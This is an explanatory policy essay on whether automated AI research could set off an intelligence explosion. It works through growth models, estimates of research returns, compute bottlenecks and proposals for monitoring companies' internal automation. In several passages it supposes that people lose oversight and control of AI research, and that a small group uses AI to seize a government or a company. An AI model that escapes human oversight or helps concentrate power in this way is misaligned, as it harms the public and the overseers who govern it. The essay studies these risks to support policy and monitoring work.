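# Could an intelligence explosion outrun society's capacity to adapt? The policy case for monitoring automated AI research

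## What an intelligence explosion is and what monitoring AI research would mean

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems themselves, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades it was discussed mostly in popular books, on internet forums and by a few philosophers. It has since become a public policy question. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, inside a few companies whose internal work is only partly visible to outsiders.

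Monitoring AI research would mean regularly informing governments or independent auditors how much of the research AI systems carry out, how fast progress is moving as a result, and whether people still understand and control the work. Advocates of monitoring fear that laws, defences and labour markets would adjust too slowly to an intelligence explosion that nobody outside the AI companies had foreseen.

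### The stages of AI research and what automating them means

AI research and development (R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including work on their safety and security. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: researchers choose ideas, design experiments to test them, run the experiments and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do any part of this cycle.

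Choosing ideas means deciding what is worth testing, such as a new training technique or a guess about why a model misbehaves. An AI system that automates this stage proposes, filters and ranks candidate ideas. The evidence is still early. In a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and sometimes outperformed human experts.

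Designing an experiment largely means writing and debugging code, and generating or collecting the data to train or evaluate a model. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code over many steps, have quickly improved at the coding work, and AI systems also produce some of the data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code.

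Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program. A large training run is harder, because researchers must spread the work efficiently over many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene during the run. AI systems could take over some of the watching and troubleshooting, though there is little data on how well they do it. They already draw charts and pick out patterns across many runs when results are analyzed.

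AI research can be automated to different degrees. A researcher may use an AI system only to suggest hypotheses, or a company may deploy teams of artificial researchers that carry out the entire research cycle. As automation increases, people's work can also shift, for instance from writing experiments to checking that an AI system designed and ran them correctly. A high share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence about whether people or AI systems decide which experiments to run.

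The same shift creates an oversight problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide oversight into understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, since AI systems leave extensive logs and a company can watch them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept. It could also widen the gap, because AI systems can produce more code and experiments than people have time to review, and researchers who give up hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

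### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to the software loop

The expectation that thinking machines would quickly overtake people is older than Good's phrase, though Good added a particular mechanism. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that such machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected an "explosive" development in science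 to follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before. He also foresaw unemployment, because robots would be efficient, and overpopulation, because medicine would eliminate disease. He hoped that the machines would suggest political and economic remedies for the problems they had caused. He guessed that the date would be 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he doubted it.

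The better-known version came three years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successors would design better ones in turn. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess how later ones would work.

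The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument in *The Singularity* in a way that exposes its gaps. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His two premises are that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Good's reasoning supports only the second, so the first needs separate grounds. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. Chalmers added the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, which could include a war or a deliberate decision to prevent the research.

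Good's argument also doesn't specify how fast the explosion would be. Chalmers, in his cautious version, allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, which would give society far more time to adapt than a step taking months. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a separate argument about speed alone. Suppose that chip designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work. Once the designers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on until physical limits stop the process. Chalmers pointed out that this speedup and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

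Solomonoff's loop ignores the time that it takes to manufacture a new chip. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts such delays at the centre and separates three feedback loops according to what the AI systems improve:

| Loop | What AI systems improve | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, code, and enhancements made after initial training | About three months to train a new leading model; less for later enhancements |
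| Chip technology | The design of computer chips and of the processes for making them | Many months to fit the technology into factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build new factories |

The software loop is the fastest because a company can put a better model to work on the next one as soon as it exists, using the compute it already has (the hardware and processing time used to train and run models and test ideas). Forethought also expects companies to automate this loop first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the necessary data themselves and have direct access to their own workflows. By contrast, much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice in other firms, and automating chip production would require advanced robots.

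A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If the software feedback loop proved too weak for that, software and chips together could still produce a less sudden explosion. The difference matters for monitoring because a wave of factory building involves suppliers in several countries and is hard to conceal, while software progress can take place on machines that are already running. Forethought also expects a software-driven explosion to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms.

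### The paper of 28 September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is about the software-driven version. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy at the University of Cambridge published it on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation; the legal scholar Christoph Winter; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems.

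Several authors work for the companies whose research is at issue. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the economist Anton Korinek lists both Anthropic and his university as affiliations, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The paper lists Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, but *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. According to Stan, the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

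These ties are a good reason to take the question seriously, because people inside the companies know the state of automation better than anyone else, and here some of them ask for constraints on their own employers. But AI companies also have a commercial interest in the belief that their products are about to transform the world. The paper's main figures on automation come from company publications, one of which Clark co-wrote, so they still need an independent check.

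Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in AI research. As AI systems become better and faster at research, a company can run many copies at once, in effect enlarging its research staff. This staff produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. The process does not require a single machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Frictions such as diminishing returns and a shortage of compute for experiments could stop it, but Chan, Winter and colleagues offer a tentative growth calculation to suggest that progress could overcome them. They also concede that it is hard to say precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion, which makes the start of one harder to detect.

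They see three main risks. New capabilities could arrive faster than society can steer them or adapt to them. People could lose oversight of AI research, and with it control over the resulting systems. And checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government could erode, because these checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They ask policymakers to gain visibility into the automation of AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Visibility means that governments or independent auditors can know how far a company has automated its AI research and with what effects. Proposals for achieving it include regular company reports on set indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, and embedded auditors, who are independent examiners working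 inside a company with continuing access to its staff, records and systems.

### The four links of the policy argument

The case for monitoring as a protection against an intelligence explosion depends on four claims: acceleration is possible, society would adapt too slowly, the evidence is hidden inside companies, and seeing that evidence early would allow a useful response. If any of these claims is false, monitoring may still be useful for other reasons, such as checking on the oversight gap, but it would no longer serve its advocates' main purpose.

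The case for monitoring requires only that an intelligence explosion be possible. If one were certain, or certainly impossible, there would be less need to measure anything. One common piece of evidence for acceleration is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues put the horizon of the most advanced model of the time at one hour and ten minutes on coding tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that if the faster trend held, AI systems would complete tasks of several months by mid-2028. That would show that AI systems can do more of the research,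 but not that research as a whole speeds up, because success on tests does not always carry over to real projects and the tasks that remain for people could hold everything else back. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan, Winter and colleagues themselves regard an explosion as far from certain.

Adaptation means changing laws, defences, institutions and habits to limit the harm from a new capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that it already takes years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Faster progress could displace workers before they can retrain, or push governments into hasty and unenforceable rules. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that there would be no time for the slow trial and error by which institutions usually learn. People disagree about how much AI could speed up adaptation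 too, as Good hoped when he suggested that the machines would help to solve the problems they create. The effect probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital and might accelerate together. In biology, Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

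The evidence is hidden because companies often use a model inside their own operations, which is called internal use, before they release it publicly or without ever releasing it. A company could therefore automate much of its research with systems that no outsider has tested. Some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) publish figures on their own automation, although Chan, Winter and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think that outsiders could also estimate a company's research headcount and its division of compute from public sources. But outsiders cannot easily learn how much the AI systems contribute to important research decisions, or how often reviewers miss the systems' errors.

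The last claim, that early warning would allow a useful response, has received the least work. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who has the time and authority to act on it and knows what to do. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. That requires deciding what evidence is enough, and no one has done so yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported several metrics of its automated research without proposing a level at which any of them would trigger limits, and that the metrics of Chan, Padarath and colleagues also lack a clear threshold for excessive automation.

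## How fast AI progress could accelerate

If AI systems carried out all AI research, the feedback loop would still have to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each further step takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback would probably outweigh diminishing returns, even with a fixed stock of chips. Both later co-authored the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which includes a calculation based on this argument in its supplement. In that calculation, AI progress becomes ten times faster than today about 17 months after full automation.

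The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. The numbers that go into it are much less certain.

### An equation for research progress

The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying model in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Applied to AI research, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, meaning how good the algorithms, data and code are. One way to measure it is by the compute needed to reach a given performance. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A grows. E is effective research labour, which can come from people or from AI systems doing equivalent work.

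The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Jones expected a value of 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a research staff of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles, and the company has to double its staff to keep improving at the same rate.

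Under full automation, the research staff consists of AI systems, so E grows as software improves. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI system, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. This is exact when software gains reduce the compute needed to run AI systems. When the gains reduce the compute needed for training, the company gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective staff grows in the same proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

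Substituting kA for E gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β and measure how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1.

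### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The two exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76 per cent, as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements now double the efficiency of training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

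4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Software quality would by then have risen 512-fold, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If r is below 1, progress from the same starting point slows over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ were 0.70 and β were 1.00. Each doubling would then take 2^0.30, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before.

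| | r ≈ 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 100% | 123% |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | About two weeks | 4.5 months | About two years |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 8.9 years |
| Pace afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times as fast | Unchanged | About 15% as fast |

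AI systems do all of the research and improve their successors in all three columns, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

The 17-month figure is also less robust than the claim that r exceeds 1. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 but increases the estimate from 17 months to about 32. The data constrain the individual exponents poorly, and a λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of discovery. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is the source of the estimates, call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

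The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. An often-used 2024 estimate is threefold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts it at tenfold. With the same exponents, the threefold estimate would delay the tenfold acceleration to about 29 months after full automation, and the tenfold estimate would bring it forward to about 14 months.

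The equation also breaks down soon after the point where Chan and colleagues stop. If doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and suggests treating the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over earlier. The model could still describe a long stretch of the rise well, as exponential growth does for the early spread of an epidemic.

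### Where the estimates of r come from

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. They measured the results of that effort using existing estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

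The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. These results make an explosion plausible, but only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, so the results for the other two fields are also compatible with progress that fades.

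Paper counts are a rough guide to the effort behind an advance. The Transformer, the design underlying modern language models, uses connections between layers that came largely from work on computer vision, which a count of language papers misses. Including every neighbouring field would overcount, since most vision papers contribute nothing to language models. Ho and Whitfill's measure of results is just as rough. They had only one average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume constant progress, although the arrival of models trained to reason step by step may have sped it up.

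They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year on a logarithmic scale, its staff by 0.85, and software efficiency in language models by 1.1. Compute made up roughly two thirds of the research budget. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the budget-weighted average growth of compute and staff gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues, using similar data, settle on 1. The paper counts thus point to an explosion, while the companies' inputs put r almost exactly on the threshold. But the second method is also biased, because it leaves out academic research, whose staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including them would raise r.

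Both methods may also credit researchers with progress that depended on having more chips, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period. The Transformer's advantage, for example, is much larger in big training runs than in small ones. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips than the historical record suggests. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates ignore gains made after a model's initial training, and one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. The direction of the overall error is unknown.

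### Twenty million researchers and the limits of parallel work

The growth calculation begins at today's pace of progress, but on the day of full automation the research staff would already be far larger than today's. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced on average 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day:

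10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If the estimate of tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Chan and colleagues add that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

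The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's weaker ones. It also counts all of a company's capacity for running models, leaving none for its customers.

Even if the headcount is right, putting it directly into the equation can give an absurd result. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million artificial ones, then with λ = 1.40, research would immediately become about 400,000 times faster. Economists developed and tested the model on economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and it contains no limit on how much work can proceed at the same time. Ho and Whitfill point out that some experiments have to finish before others can begin, no matter how many researchers are available.

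In an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, the current level of software quality limits how much a sudden addition of researchers can achieve. This removes the absurd initial jump, but the model is harder to fit to data, so it hasn't yet produced a competing date. Chan and colleagues, who cite Trammell's 2026 paper on the subject, accept that their own equation may not hold for extremely large workforces.

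One experiment suggests how quickly additional AI labour can lose its value. Researchers at METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training time human programmers compete to reduce. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and better models may take longer to run out of ideas. But if the pattern held for AI research in general, most of the 20 million would add very little.

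### Compute for experiments

A larger staff of AI researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use for experiments today. Chan and colleagues leave this constraint out of their growth calculation for simplicity, and it may be the most important omission.

Ho and Whitfill assume, as a baseline, that labour can partly replace compute, and that each contributes to research in proportion to its share of the budget. If compute makes up two thirds of the budget and stays fixed, only the remaining third of the research input can grow. This cuts r to a third of its estimated value and brings all their estimates of r below 1. Applying the same correction to the numbers of Chan and colleagues lowers r from 1.39 to about 0.46, and nine doublings then take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

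In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed when the relative price of the two changed. In one version of the analysis, labour and compute were substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with more researchers. The other version allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, labour and compute were strong complements, so extra researchers achieved little without extra chips. The data don't show which version is right.

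Eth and Davidson suggest a way around the shortage. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. This works if small experiments show what will work at full scale. If they don't, the gain disappears, because the same improvements let a company train a larger leading model, and realistic tests for the next model must grow by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small training runs, and automated research might improve these predictions. It might also focus on algorithms that work well with little compute, which companies have had less reason to look for while their supply of chips kept growing.

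A shortage of compute wouldn't rule out a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which labour and compute are moderate complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress at most about 30-fold, which is still well above the tenfold acceleration in the growth calculation. The acceleration would fade because research effort would be capped while ideas became harder to find. But even a temporary acceleration of that size could be too fast for a government to respond to.

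### Hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs

Full automation is an assumption. If people still had to do some of the research, that part could hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that are both needed to train a model. If each accounts for half of the compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Progress would spurt and then stall unless AI could also improve the other process.

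According to Chan and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) shows that sufficiently fast automation could overcome such bottlenecks, because the share of work left to people would shrink quickly enough. However, the result covers research on both software and hardware, so it only indirectly supports the possibility of an explosion driven by software alone. There is also no good evidence on which tasks will be hard to automate.

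The time it takes to train models also limits how fast progress can accelerate. A new leading model takes about three months to train, while the third doubling in the growth calculation takes only 2.6 months. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that growth can't shoot up to infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last.

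Companies could shorten the rounds by continuing to improve an existing model after its initial training, or by using gains in training efficiency to finish a run sooner. The second method uses part of the efficiency gain for speed instead of capability, because on fixed hardware a run a third as long uses a third of the compute. Nobody knows how much time either method could save.

Even with a fixed three months between generations, the improvement from one model to the next could keep growing if each model contributed more to its successor. Society would then face fewer but larger jumps. Ord regards such jumps as dangerous because they would leave no chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate ability.

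### Data and the breadth of progress

The growth calculation also does not account for the supply of training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies increasingly get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well, because an AI system can change training code, run it and measure the effect. It suits biology less, because feedback there comes from slow and expensive experiments.

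Researchers disagree about how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, the effect on r would depend on whether AI systems can produce good data themselves. Some data improvements, such as filtering poor text out of a training set, may work only once, but automated researchers could take on others, such as designing new practice environments for AI systems.

An intelligence explosion could be narrow, because feedback is fast in some fields and slow in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI systems find better algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Only the algorithm-finding abilities need to improve for the feedback loop to run. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow ones where results are hard to check. Most institutions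 would then have more time to adapt than the growth calculation implies, but people who defend computer systems would get little extra time.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

The calculations so far concern a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now. In the 15 September revision of their July 2026 paper, they conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though the loops appear to be getting stronger. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems could keep speeding up progress without any growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires at least this kind of acceleration.

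The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one scale. On past evidence, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Assuming that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms (r = 1), progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research more than 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would be enough to double the research effort.

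To estimate how much productivity rises per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance in programming. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by roughly half, but the growth calculation assumes that research effort doubles. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

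The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff overstated their gains. Speeding up people's work also raises research output by a smaller factor, because labour is only one input. But an average over more than a year can hide a much higher return at the end of it. In a note published by METR (2026) on 22 July, two of the authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues go a little further, writing that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The estimate cannot be used to date a crossing.

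In a forecasting study from August 2025, before most of this evidence appeared, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 8 per cent.

A small group of researchers produced the work behind all these estimates. Parker Whitfill is an author of the estimates of r, the study of compute and labour, and the calibration of the present loop, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be. A more important problem is that they all lack the same data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and without those figures nobody can calculate how fast research effort is growing. They suggest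 that companies ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill propose a stricter test, in which a company would give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the results. Outsiders could run small versions of this test, but checking whether the results hold at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

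## A century of change in ten years: whether institutions could keep up

Faster AI research would affect the rest of society through the systems it produced and the inventions those systems made possible. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that he was not sure society is ready for the changes that fully automated AI research implies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought show how large such changes could be by imagining all the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925.

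### The last century in ten years

In this compressed history, the first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions in a single year.

Compressing a century into ten years would leave leaders much less time for nuclear decisions. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the first bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The world then comes close to nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more than once a year on average. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, shrinks to 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.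 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

The 31-hour crisis is a doubtful guide to what faster research would do, because the people in both governments would still have needed days to read, argue and reply. Faster research would have shortened the time between dangerous inventions, leaving less time to make rules after a scare. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If technology had advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy had not sped up, those 23 years would have contained 230 years' worth of technical change.

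MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. They call the realistic case "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people think, learn and negotiate at their old speed and many institutions keep their fixed schedules. So in the second version of their thought experiment, the century lasts as long as usual, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have to make the same number of decisions with a tenth of the usual time to understand each new development.

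### Whether a century of progress could fit into a decade

Chan and colleagues' growth calculation concerned AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim more broadly that AI would probably drive a hundred years of progress in technology as a whole within ten years.

They start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. By their 2025 estimates, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these increase the amount of research that AI systems can do about 25-fold a year. This adds little to total research effort while AI systems do a small part of the world's research, but once they do as much as people, the total grows at nearly the AI rate.

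Using the same kind of growth model as for AI software, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. Even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments, they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

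Institutions could therefore face a large acceleration even if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. But the argument needs AI systems that can do almost all the thinking involved in research, and its allowance for experiments is a guess. Extra thinking can't shorten a drug trial that has to last two years. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, writing that even AI systems superior to people in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

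A century of progress is also an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it could occur with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced far enough. A legislature would find it easier to adapt to a hundred years of progress in pure mathematics than to twenty years of progress in genetic engineering, so the danger depends on which fields accelerate.

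### Which problems can wait for better AI

If AI systems became that capable, they might also solve the problems their arrival caused. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, extra money spent today on searching for drugs by hand would help only until AI systems could search much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the acceleration.

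Other problems would arise before AI could help solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government or an AI company. The group would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to undo the takeover. New weapons and AI-driven manipulation of public debate might also arrive before AI systems that can counter them.

Some opportunities to prepare and reach agreements would close early. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or build an institution, and officials who will make decisions during an acceleration need time beforehand to learn the subject. Bargaining also becomes harder once people can see who is winning. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources created by advanced AI to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them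 had won, it would have no reason to share. A winner might also break an earlier agreement, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments to share are very hard to make.

They also want governments to get help from AI sooner. When they wrote, procurement and confidentiality rules kept officials doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain from easily using the best publicly available models. A government could remove such obstacles in advance. During an acceleration, a few months might determine whether useful advice arrived before the problem did.

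### Why vaccines and retraining would lag

AI speeds up only the parts of a defence that AI can do. Viruses and vaccines are the clearest example, because both begin with design but then depend on the physical world in different ways.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile group needs ten months to design a dangerous virus and two to produce it, while defenders need two months to design a vaccine and ten to test it, manufacture it and give it to people. Both sides take a year. If AI makes all design work ten times faster, the attackers finish in three months and the defenders in a little over ten. The attackers now have a lead of about seven months, during which the virus can spread by itself.

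The gap would be smaller if producing the virus were the hard part, and governments can make production harder by controlling materials and equipment. They can also prepare the slower defences in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, building systems that detect new pathogens and installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. These measures would work against a virus that nobody has designed yet. Chan and colleagues warn that models capable of advanced biology might arrive before adequate safeguards against their misuse.

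AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain. Once an AI system can do a job reliably, its developer can supply it to thousands of employers at once. A worker who loses that job has to choose another occupation, learn it, perhaps get a licence, and find an employer. AI tutors might shorten the lessons, but people still need time to practise, and someone with a family and a mortgage may be unable to study full-time. If AI keeps improving quickly, the new occupation may be automated before a two-year course ends. Faster training would not solve this, because the worker could not know which skills would keep their value.

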